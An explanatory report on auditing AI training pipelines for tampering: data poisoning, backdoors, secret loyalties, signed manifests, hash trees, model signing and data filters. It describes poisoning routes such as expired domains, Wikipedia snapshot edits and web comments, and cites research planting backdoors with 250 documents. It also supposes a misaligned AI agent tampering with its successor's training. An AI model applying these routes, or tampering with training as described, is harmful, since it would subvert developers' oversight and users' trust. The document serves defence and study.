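# Regular audits of AI training pipelines as a protection for model integrity

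## What a training pipeline is and how it can be tampered with

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can alter the data, the training process or the stored weights can therefore alter the model's behaviour, and may do so without leaving any suspicious code.

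A training pipeline is the chain of steps from collecting data to storing a finished model, along with the people, code and machines involved. An audit checks the pipeline at given points for signs of tampering.

Two documents set out much of the field. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives guidance on securing data, mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, deals with the most advanced general-purpose models and covers their weights as well as their data. They divide the defences into four: securing the machines, auditing the data, auditing the model, and controlling the model while it runs. They judge all four to be badly underdeveloped.

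### From web page to finished model

The pipeline begins when developers collect text from the public web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and add code, books and licensed material. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. At this step, anyone who can write on a web page, such as its owner, a commenter or a Wikipedia editor, can change the training data. Poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

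Filtering comes next. Software extracts the text from each page, discards documents that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language, removes duplicates, and scores the rest for quality. Graf and colleagues point out that these filters, which are meant to remove junk, were not designed to catch hostile text. The engineers who write and run the filters can also change them. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an insider who replaces a good filter with a worse one, or who corrupts the examples used to train the filter.

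The filtered dataset then sits in storage, where anyone with write access can add, delete or edit data. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A manifest is a signed list of the files in a dataset and their hashes.

Pre-training is the first, large stage, on broad data. Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves. Typically the developer first trains the model on example answers, then on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test. Throughout, the engineers running the training control the code, the settings and the order of the data. Post-training data is much smaller than pre-training data and mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne think tampering with it generally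 requires inside access. They also suspect companies vet it less carefully than web data, because they expect attacks from the web but may trust their own staff too much. Some post-training data comes from outside firms, some from users' ratings of answers, and a growing share from other models. If one of those models is compromised, it may pass the problem on to the model being trained.

Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different moments. Someone with access to the storage system could replace a checkpoint, or the finished model, with a different one. At release, someone approves a particular copy and loads it onto the servers that answer users. Whoever controls that step decides whether users get the tested model. Other developers may build on the released model, and the NSA and its partners warn that poisoned data can compromise those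 later models too.

### Integrity, and three ways of protecting it

Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. Integrity is a long-standing goal of information security, alongside confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the system running). Under this definition, a modification can breach integrity by being either secret or unauthorised, so a secret change to a model is still a breach even if a chief executive with full authority ordered it.

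The agencies' guidance also defines integrity more narrowly for data in transit, as the degree to which the data "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". If a developer copies and stores a poisoned web page without error, the file meets this definition because nothing has changed since it arrived, but a model trained on it may still learn behaviour that nobody at the company wanted. Showing that a file is unaltered therefore takes different work from showing that its contents were sound in the first place.

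An audit is a check against stated criteria, made at a given point by someone who did not do the work, with recorded findings. A filter automatically removes data as it flows past, and may leave no recorded findings. An auditor might examine the filter to see whether the approved version ran and what it let through. Runtime monitoring is automated watching of a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internal activity while it is in use. Banerjee and Aarne classify filters as "data auditing", but it is useful to keep filters and audits separate because a developer can run excellent filters for years without an outsider ever checking them.

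A check's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good items it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. It can be very low even when the false positive rate is low, if bad items are rare enough. Checks on the model itself can be black-box, using only the model's answers, or white-box, with access to its weights and internal activity.

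### What tampering can do to a model

The crudest aim of tampering is sabotage, which makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne consider this fairly easy to detect, because developers measure capability constantly and would notice a drop.

Their other category is subversion, where the model ends up working for the attacker. At the mild end is systematic bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's view of events. A biased model shows its bias in answer after answer, so an evaluator can find it by asking about the sensitive subject many times. (Agreeing on what a neutral answer would look like is harder.)

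A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The trigger might be a phrase or something in the model's context, such as signs that it is working on a government's software. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an evaluator who does not know the trigger can test the model for a long time without finding the backdoor.

A secret loyalty is a planted, undisclosed tendency of a model to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, calls that actor the principal, who might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. How near the threat is depends on the definition. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the top of their scale for models that scheme on the principal's behalf and adapt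 to avoid discovery. They judged that current models could not yet do this but might soon, an assessment that dates quickly. The position paper uses a looser definition, which requires only that the model's outputs advance the principal's interests without disclosure. It reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept models whose loyalties, in this sense, escape black-box auditing. It also reports that a deployed frontier model was found to consult one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This case shows that such behaviour can reach the public, but does not by itself show that anyone planted it.

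### Who might do it

An outsider who edits public data needs no access to the company, but can't be sure that the text will be collected, survive the filters, or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to be limited to crude attempts of this kind. Suppliers are better placed to tamper, because a firm that sells labelled examples, or a developer whose model serves as the starting point for someone else's, hands over material that the buyer can inspect only in part. The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers ask for formal certification that datasets and models are free of known compromised data, though this helps more against careless suppliers than against dishonest ones.

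Insiders have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Junior engineers handle the data and the weights directly. Executives may never touch either, but Banerjee and Aarne single them out because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that should catch them. An auditor who reports to such an executive is therefore a poor check on that executive.

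Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among likely attackers. States have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, and they can recruit insiders, but the diplomatic damage they would suffer if caught restrains them. The list also includes misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. AI companies already use models to write code, and many want them to automate AI research, so a misaligned model could get the chance to tamper with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models they considered probably lacked the ability to do this, but far more capable models have appeared since. They leave out ordinary criminals because they consider ransomware more profitable.

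All of these rankings are informed judgement. There is no list of known incidents long enough to count from.

### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Earlier experiments assumed that a larger training set protects a model by diluting poisoned data, and they gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), that percentage is an implausible amount of text for an attacker to supply.

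Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger. They counted it as working if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50.

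The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to implant it in models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but the extra text did not protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smaller model's training data and 0.00016% of the larger model's.

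The largest model read 260 billion tokens, or roughly 260 million documents if each averages 1,000 tokens. An auditor who read a million of them at random would expect to come across about one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would still have to recognise it. Reading samples is therefore an impractical way to find poison at this level, and it gets less practical as datasets grow, because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same.

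In post-training, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though how practical that would be is less well studied.

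The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which is about as harmless as a backdoor can be. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that the team chose gibberish partly because researchers can measure it directly after pre-training, whereas something like insecure code usually needs further training before it shows. The results don't establish whether the same small number of poisoned documents would be enough to produce more complex behaviour or to backdoor models much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a side experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but the team did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training.

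More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pre-training survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The poison made up at most 0.1% of the data, and the backdoor grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend with poison that instilled a mild preference for one company over its rival. Post-training left about 40% of that effect in their smallest model and under 15% in their two largest. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary training can correct a general preference because it shows in the model's usual behaviour, while a dormant backdoor does not. Neither study tests this explanation, and all of the models are small compared with those that companies sell.

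Anthropic also points out an advantage for defenders, who can inspect both the dataset and the trained model at leisure after the attacker has committed to the poisoned text. This helps only developers who keep the data and carry out the inspection.

### How exposed the public web is

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen text into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already found this difficulty to be smaller than most people assumed, and described two weaknesses.

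One attack concerned datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. To save storage and avoid copyright trouble, the publishers of many image collections distribute only the addresses, and each user downloads the pictures. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two widely used collections, each with hundreds of millions of images. They bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned.

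The other attack concerned Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots taken on a known schedule, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated, in what they called a conservative analysis, that 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents could be altered this way. They added that limits on editing and bans on offending accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. The agencies' 2025 guidance includes the 6.5% figure but omits this qualification.

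These figures are now out of date. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets began to include hashes of their images, so that a downloader can reject any image that has changed. The researchers also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain route, and found none.

More recently, Graf and colleagues traced text through an open pipeline. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so they studied public comments, which are more widespread. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had public comments. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that text aimed at a random page ends up in the dataset. They point out that this is more than Wikipedia's entire share,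 though the comparison assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl. They also tested only one pipeline, independent of any company, posted nothing on live sites, and may have counted pages whose owners block automated comments.

The filters removed most of the inserted text, but for reasons unrelated to its hostility, and they removed almost as large a share of ordinary comments. If a few hundred documents are enough to compromise a model, a pipeline that discards nearly everything can still let through too many.

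### The DeepSeek R1 claim

People often cite one case as proof that a major model has already been poisoned. In the post *Poison in the Pipeline* (February 2025), Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator wrote that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had learned to drop its safety limits from text in a public code repository. Pliny, a pseudonymous specialist in jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), had filled the repository with jailbreaks for more than 25 models. A prompt that mentioned Pliny's name and work made R1 misbehave, reportedly without any connection to the internet. The post concludes that the repository must have been in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne state the claim as fact but cite only this post.

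The evidence for this is weak. Figueroa and Pliny inferred the cause from the model's answers without seeing DeepSeek's data, and they do not describe testing a similar prompt that left Pliny out. Pliny also co-wrote the post, which sets out to demonstrate Pliny's own influence.

There are also more ordinary explanations. R1 was easy to jailbreak in general. ITPro, a technology news site, reported that the model did poorly in safety tests by the networking company Cisco and that the security firm Wallarm had also jailbroken it. In an announcement quoted by the news site The Stack, Pliny attributed a similar episode with another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, to the model's search tool, which had fetched text that Pliny had put online months before. That is an attack on a model in use and involves no poisoned training data.

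R1's training data may well have included Pliny's repository, since it included a great deal of the public web. Even if it did, the repository may not have caused the failure. To find out, someone would need DeepSeek's record of what went into the training data, and ideally a second model trained without the repository.

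## Checking the records: hashes, signatures and logs

The DeepSeek dispute remains unresolved for lack of a record of the training data. If a developer keeps such a record, an auditor can use it to determine whether the data now in storage is byte-for-byte identical to the data the developer accepted.

### From accepted file to signed manifest

When the data arrives, a program computes a hash of each file, typically with a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits. A hash is usable as evidence because it is hard to find two files that produce the same hash, and hard to find a file that produces a given hash (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*). Someone who alters a document therefore can't keep adjusting it until it produces the original hash.

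The developer then lists the hashes in a manifest and uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a digital signature from the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the private key and that the manifest has not changed since it was signed.

The signed manifest goes into an append-only store, where people can add entries but can't edit or remove old ones. The NSA and its partners recommend handling later changes to the data in the same way. If an engineer crops an image for training, they add the cropped version as a new entry, note what changed and sign it, leaving the original in place.

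An auditor who does not maintain the dataset checks the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. A match means the file has not changed since the developer signed the manifest. A mismatch, a missing file or an extra file is a finding. The auditor needs to get the manifest and the public key from somewhere the dataset's maintainers can't rewrite, because otherwise they could change the files and supply a new manifest and key to match.

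### Finding one altered file among a million

For a large dataset, developers can arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the dataset has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) files, the program hashes each file, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. Each further round halves the number again. After 20 rounds a single hash remains, called the root, which depends on every file in the dataset.

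Suppose someone changes one comma in file 700,001. The hash of that file changes, and so do the 20 hashes above it, ending with the root. The auditor rebuilds the tree, sees that the new root differs from the signed one, and works downwards:

1. The hash covering files 1 to 524,288 matches the record, so the change is in the other half.
2. The hash covering files 524,289 to 786,432 does not match, so the change is in that quarter.
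3. The hash covering files 524,289 to 655,360 matches, which leaves files 655,361 to 786,432.

Each comparison halves the range, and after 20 of them only file 700,001 is left. If several files have changed, the auditor has to follow both branches wherever both differ.

The 20 comparisons save little work, because the auditor still has to read and hash every file once, and a computer can then compare a million pairs of hashes almost instantly. The tree is useful mainly for other reasons. The developer has to guard one 32-byte root instead of a list of a million hashes. Gan and Ghodsi note that after a legitimate change to one file, the program recomputes only the path from that file to the root. Two sites that hold copies of the dataset can find where the copies differ by exchanging a few dozen hashes. A developer can also prove that a particular document was in the dataset by handing over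 the document and 20 neighbouring hashes, without revealing the other files.

### When the check fails

The NSA and its partners want the database's certificate checked whenever a training run opens the database. If the check fails, their rule is to abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications.

A failed certificate is a reason to audit everything, even though a hash tree can identify an altered file. The tree can identify only files that differ from the manifest, and a failed certificate puts the manifest itself in doubt. Whoever had access to change one entry probably had access to change others, and may have done so when nobody was comparing hashes.

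The rule will also stop runs for innocent reasons, such as an expired certificate or a failing disk. A small company loses an afternoon when this happens, but a developer with tens of thousands of chips waiting loses enough money that a manager might be tempted to let the run proceed despite the failed check. The rule is therefore safer if software enforces it and any override needs a second person's approval.

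### Following the data through the pipeline

A manifest describes a dataset at one moment, but the data legitimately changes between collection and training, since filters discard most of it. To trace these changes, the auditor needs a log entry for each transformation that records the hash of the input manifest, the program's version and settings, the hash of the output manifest, who ran the program and when. Each step's output hash should match the next step's input hash, and it won't if someone has edited the data in between. Because a filter is ordinary software, the auditor can often rerun the recorded version on a sample of the recorded input and check that it keeps the same documents.

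Banerjee and Aarne value these logs mainly for investigations. If a developer later discovers poisoned data, the log can show which transformation may have let it in and which datasets it reached. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* gives a similar example, in which an attacker compromises a training platform so that every model trained there has a backdoor. Good records let the company identify those models. Google therefore recommends recording the version of the machine-learning framework as well as the data and the model's own code.

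The other details to record depend on the kind of data. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne ask for the source address and the time of collection. With both, an auditor who learns that a domain changed hands in March can identify every page the developer took from it afterwards. For synthetic data, they want to know which model wrote each sample, because a model can pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. This works only when both models derive from the same base model, so Banerjee and Aarne advise special care with text written by the model being trained.

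Auditors also check who opened the data, who changed it and who approved the changes. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, suggests watching for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. It recommends that different people write, review and deploy the material that shapes an AI agent's behaviour after pre-training. An auditor can compare the storage system's log with the approvals. Changes that were never approved need explaining, as do changes that go beyond the approval, such as edits to forty files when only one was approved.

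An identifier and a hash tie the record to one exact dataset without requiring the developer to hand over the data, which may be confidential. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes this aim as "binding" rather than "exposure".

### Planting bad samples to test the filter

An auditor can hash the filter to confirm that the approved program is installed, but this doesn't show that the program works. Someone may have corrupted the examples used to train it, or the data may be bypassing it.

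A canary test checks this directly. The auditor plants samples that the filter should catch and sees whether any get through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that if any do, the filter may have been compromised, but good filters miss some samples too. Suppose the approved filter misses 1% of samples of a certain kind, and the auditor plants 50. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will get through even if nothing is wrong. If someone has substituted a filter that misses 10%, about five will get through on average. The auditor therefore needs to know the filter's normal miss rate and plant more than a handful of canaries to detect a rise.

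A filter that catches every canary may still miss unfamiliar kinds of poisoned data. The auditor should keep the canaries secret from the people who run the filter and change them between tests. Before training begins, the auditor should also remove any canaries the filter missed, because they would otherwise poison the training data.

### Checking that the model in use is the approved one

The same method works on a finished model. A model consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signed manifest for the whole set, because separate signatures complicate checking and can leave the files mismatched. The person checking the model verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk and accepts the model only if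 every hash matches the manifest.

The coalition wants developers to sign a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter it between then and publication, and a signature added only at publication would not reveal the change. The coalition also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile, as evidence that the release followed a trusted process.

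After release, the auditor compares the hash of the model on the servers with that of the approved reference. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the auditor can detect a replacement without knowing how it behaves or what its trigger might be. If the approved model is itself sound, this is one of the most dependable checks available.

Checking the hash of a model's weights has two practical weaknesses. A compromised server could report the correct hash while running other weights, which is presumably why Banerjee and Aarne want the check to go through a hardware-enforced channel. The check also doesn't cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone could replace the prompt with one containing a backdoor's trigger. The hash of the weights would still match, so the prompt needs its own approved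 version and check.

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds when an ordinary processor reads the file from start to finish. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take about four and a half hours. Their system uses a tree so that a graphics chip can hash many pieces at once. It ran up to 269 times faster than the ordinary processor they used as a baseline on models, and up to 180 times faster on datasets. They argue for checking before every use, and cite an intern's sabotage of internal models at the Chinese company ByteDance as evidence that tampering can come from inside.

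### Why a model in training has no reference hash

Comparing hashes requires a correct value fixed in advance, and a model in training doesn't have one. Each training step changes the weights slightly, and therefore the hash, and the only way to learn what the weights should be after a step is to carry it out. Even repeating the run may not help, because training is usually not exactly repeatable, and a tiny difference in rounding produces an entirely different hash.

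A developer can hash and sign each checkpoint when saving it, then verify the hash and signature before resuming training from it. This check will detect a checkpoint that someone swapped in storage, but it won't detect tampering with the training steps that produced the checkpoint, because the developer will have signed the tampered weights.

Banerjee and Aarne discuss a much fuller record, with the weights before and after each step, the data used, the settings and the random seeds. They expect it to create major storage bottlenecks. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes for the weights alone. Developers normally keep far less. Google's primer describes checkpoints as generally temporary, keeping only the latest state, and typically without metadata, so an auditor who arrives after the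 run may have very little to examine.

### How far signing has spread

Signing tools for models became practical in 2025. The main project is hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In April, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software that signs models of any format and size. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard format for the signature file, which holds the hash of every file and one signature over the whole list. The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs each model automatically at upload.

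Many people run a copy of a model that the original developer never signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, someone quantizes it, which means compressing it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The compressed file has a different hash from the original, and often a different publisher.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how well outsiders could check these copies. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no usable model file. None of the other 198 recorded enough information for someone to compress the original model again and get an identical result.

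The figure of zero is partly an artefact of the format, which has no field for the build environment (the compiler, the type of processor and the rules for rounding). Some of the files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried four of the repositories and, using only the published information, reproduced none of the files that used the most common compression setting. After they supplied two missing details, one about rounding and one about how the publisher had treated different parts of the model, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they targeted.

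Liu and Tsai argue that a signature from the person who compresses a model proves who published the file, but not that the file is faithful to the original. A dishonest publisher can validly sign a backdoored copy.

### Ingredient lists for AI

A bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a product. Software companies use these lists to find which products contain a faulty component, and several organizations are extending the idea to AI.

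In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for a bill of materials. They include hashes of the model and each dataset, where the data came from, how the developer processed it, and how any synthetic data was generated. An auditor with a complete list would have most of the reference values needed to check the data. The list covers the training itself in much less detail, and a link to documentation is enough. The group describes the elements as "not mandatory" and accepts that a bill of materials is not sufficient without security tools that use it.

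*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that a voluntary list of 48 fields can't serve as a minimum, and that some entries, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. The two main file formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets, and OWASP CycloneDX issued its first guide to the subject in March 2026. But Friedman and Leiserson judged in June that practical use was still at an early stage and that no broadly accepted minimum existed. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is more ambitious. It proposes linking signed records all the way from the training data to each answer a model gives, but it is one author's draft, not an adopted standard.

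A bill of materials can also be false. The developer normally writes it, and a signature shows only that the developer stands by it.

### What matching records can hide

A file that was already compromised when it was collected passes every check described so far. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would each have had a valid hash. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this problem for text crawled from the web, which has no original, vetted version to hash. The record can begin only when the crawler saves the page, which may already be poisoned by then.

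A change by an authorised person also passes the signature check, because that person has a valid key and a legitimate reason to use it. The signature still has some value, since it links the change to a named person and may deter someone who expects an investigation. It is weaker evidence if the key has leaked. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack on software updates as such a case, and notes that an emerging standard uses certificates that expire soon after use.

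The most serious gap appears when the tamperer controls the records. An administrator who can edit the data, manifest and log, and who holds the signing key, can change a file, rehash it and sign a new manifest. The auditor will then find that the records match the data. An append-only log prevents the administrator from rewriting old entries, but not from adding false ones or leaving events out.

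### Remedies and what they cost

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person's approval to change a dataset, update a filter or release a model. An insider then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. The requirement delays every change, though nearly all changes are innocent, and it gives little protection if the second person approves every request. It gives even less if an executive can order both people to sign.

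Write-once storage prevents anyone from altering a file after it is saved. Each correction is saved as a new copy, so storage grows steadily. Write-once storage also makes deletion difficult, and the NSA and its partners concede that a developer may need to delete old material. A developer that has to remove personal data or illegal images therefore needs a deletion procedure with its own approvals and log.

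The most direct protection against a dishonest administrator is to keep the logs in separate custody, and the custodian should be someone whom neither the engineers nor their executives can instruct. Full logs are bulky and commercially sensitive, but a developer can deposit the 32-byte root of a hash tree with an outside body at almost no cost, and the root reveals nothing readable about the data. If the administrator later rewrites the dataset and its manifest, the new root will not match the deposited one. This protects only what existed at the time of the last deposit.

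Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They admit that this could produce worse filters and would concentrate power in the few people who see everything. More generally, they say that many of these measures greatly reduce productivity, which keeps companies from adopting them.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) moves record-keeping from the developer to an independent platform. The developer submits data, a model and settings to the platform, which runs the training, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the bill of materials. In the paper's tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to all the recorded files, with negligible slowdown. Users have to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer, and developers cannot run their own code, because arbitrary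 code run during training could falsify the record. The prototype handles only simple classification and prediction tasks on tables and images, which are much simpler than training a large language model.

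## Inspecting the data itself

A poisoned web page has a valid hash if the crawler saved it correctly, so an auditor also has to inspect the files' contents. One person reading a document a minute would need more than 8,000 working years to read a billion documents. Software therefore scans most of the data, and people review small samples and some of what the software flags.

The NSA and its partners recommend that developers use anomaly detection before training and clean the data again before every run that changes the model, including fine-tuning. They admit that filtering at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor" and that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for it. They say that whoever filters the data should ideally provide test results for the filters.

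### Comparing word counts

The simplest method compares each word's frequency in the new data with its frequency in a reference set that the developer trusts, then flags documents containing words that have become much more common. Suppose a made-up word occurs 300 times in a delivery of training examples and never in a reference set of the same size. Counting the zero as a one, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of 300. The word "river", which occurs 410 times in the delivery and 380 times in the reference set, has a ratio of about 1.1.

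In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several others on data for fine-tuning chatbots. Their reference set was Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions and answers, and they chose a threshold that would flag 5% of Dolly, another ordinary dataset. They then ran the filter on a control dataset in which the bad samples contained a conspicuous made-up word as a backdoor trigger. The filter removed all of the bad samples and none of the good ones. It wrongly flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset of their own.

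The filter did so well because the planted word was unusual. A trigger made of everyday words would barely change the counts. If the reference set contains the same poison, the ratio looks normal, and if it is a few years old, new product names look suspicious. False alarms are likely to be more common in text from the open web than in a tidy set of instructions, because people coin words on the web all the time.

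### Using a language model as a judge

A developer can also have a language model read each document and flag any that look suspicious. Because this judge responds to meaning, it can in principle spot a hostile instruction written entirely in common words. In Draganov and colleagues' basic version, the judge read 1,000 samples, listed suspicious themes, and then removed matching samples from the whole dataset. In a stronger version, the researchers gave the judge a full description of the tampering, which a real auditor would rarely have.

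The basic judge removed every sample with the planted token, as the word filter had, but its false positive rate was 6.0%, compared with the filter's 0.0%. Part of that difference arose because the test counted only samples with the token as bad. The researchers explain that the judge's false positives lacked the token but contained misaligned answers, so a developer might want to remove them too. On the clean dataset, the judge flagged 7.8% of samples, about twice as many as the word filter.

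The judge did better than the word filter on subtler material. On one control dataset about food, the word filter caught none of the bad samples, even when the researchers tuned it to the attack. The fully informed judge caught all of them with no false positives. In each of two further tests, an informed judge separated 1,035 disguised examples from 1,035 ordinary ones without error.

Using a model to judge a whole training set takes relatively little extra computing. For a model of a given size, reading a token takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train on it, so a judge one-tenth the size of the model in training would add about 3% to the total, not counting the judge's instructions and answers. However, a small judge may miss things that a large one would notice. The judge is also a trained model that someone may have compromised, so it's safer to use two judges from different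 developers.

Before relying on a judge, the auditor should compare its decisions with those of people. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for a different task, detecting toxic Reddit posts, in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of online conflict over AI. Three researchers independently labelled 766 randomly chosen posts. The team then tested eight model-based detectors against these labels before running one on the full collection of more than 330,000 posts.

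This works for toxic posts because they are common. They made up 30% of posts in the forums devoted to the dispute, so a random sample contained plenty. A random sample of training data will probably contain no poison, so the auditor can only use it to measure the judge's false positives. To measure the true positive rate, the auditor has to plant known bad samples, as in the canary test.

Verifying a judge's true positive rate takes many planted samples. If the judge catches all 300 planted samples, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it misses less than 1% of similar samples. To support a claimed rate of 99.9% at the same confidence level, the auditor would have to plant about 3,000 samples, and the judge would have to catch every one.

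### Looking for outliers

Outlier detection starts by turning each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a small model computes from the text. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a program can treat each document as a point in space and look for points far from the rest.

Several methods can find suspicious points in the data. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each point from the rest. Outliers take fewer splits. Activation clustering sorts the points into groups and treats unusually small groups as suspect. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the points vary most and flags those furthest along it.

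All of these methods assume that poisoned documents are unusual, which may be false. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three text anomaly detectors and a model judge on 5,140 mathematics examples, 100 of them poisoned. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary ones on the same subject. Rarity doesn't explain the failure, since a random sample of 155 examples would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one that was poisoned.

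Poison filters also often remove harmless data, because plenty of it is unusual. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images and reports a test on collections that contained no poison. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples when all of them came from one source, and 20% when they came from a mixture of sources. Training sets for large models are mixtures by design, so an auditor who measures the false positive rate on one source may badly underestimate how much good data the filter will remove from the real dataset.

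### Finding duplicates

The NSA and its partners list duplicates mainly as a quality problem, since a model that sees the same text too often fits it too closely and performs worse on new material. Duplicates also matter for integrity, because copying a text is the easiest way to add a lot of it to the web.

Exact copies have the same hash, so a program can find them easily. Near-duplicates, which differ in formatting or a few words, are harder to find. A common method cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It then measures the similarity of two documents by dividing the number of distinct runs they share by the number that occur in either. If each document has 100 distinct runs and they share 90, the two contain 110 in total, so their similarity is 90/110, or 82%. A billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare, so the program computes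 a short signature for each document and compares only documents whose signatures partly match.

Developers usually delete all but one copy of a duplicated page, which would reduce 250 copies of a poisoned page to one. An auditor should see the list of duplicates before developers discard it. Hundreds of copies of a software licence are normal, but hundreds of near-copies of an obscure claim, all from domains registered in the same week, need an explanation.

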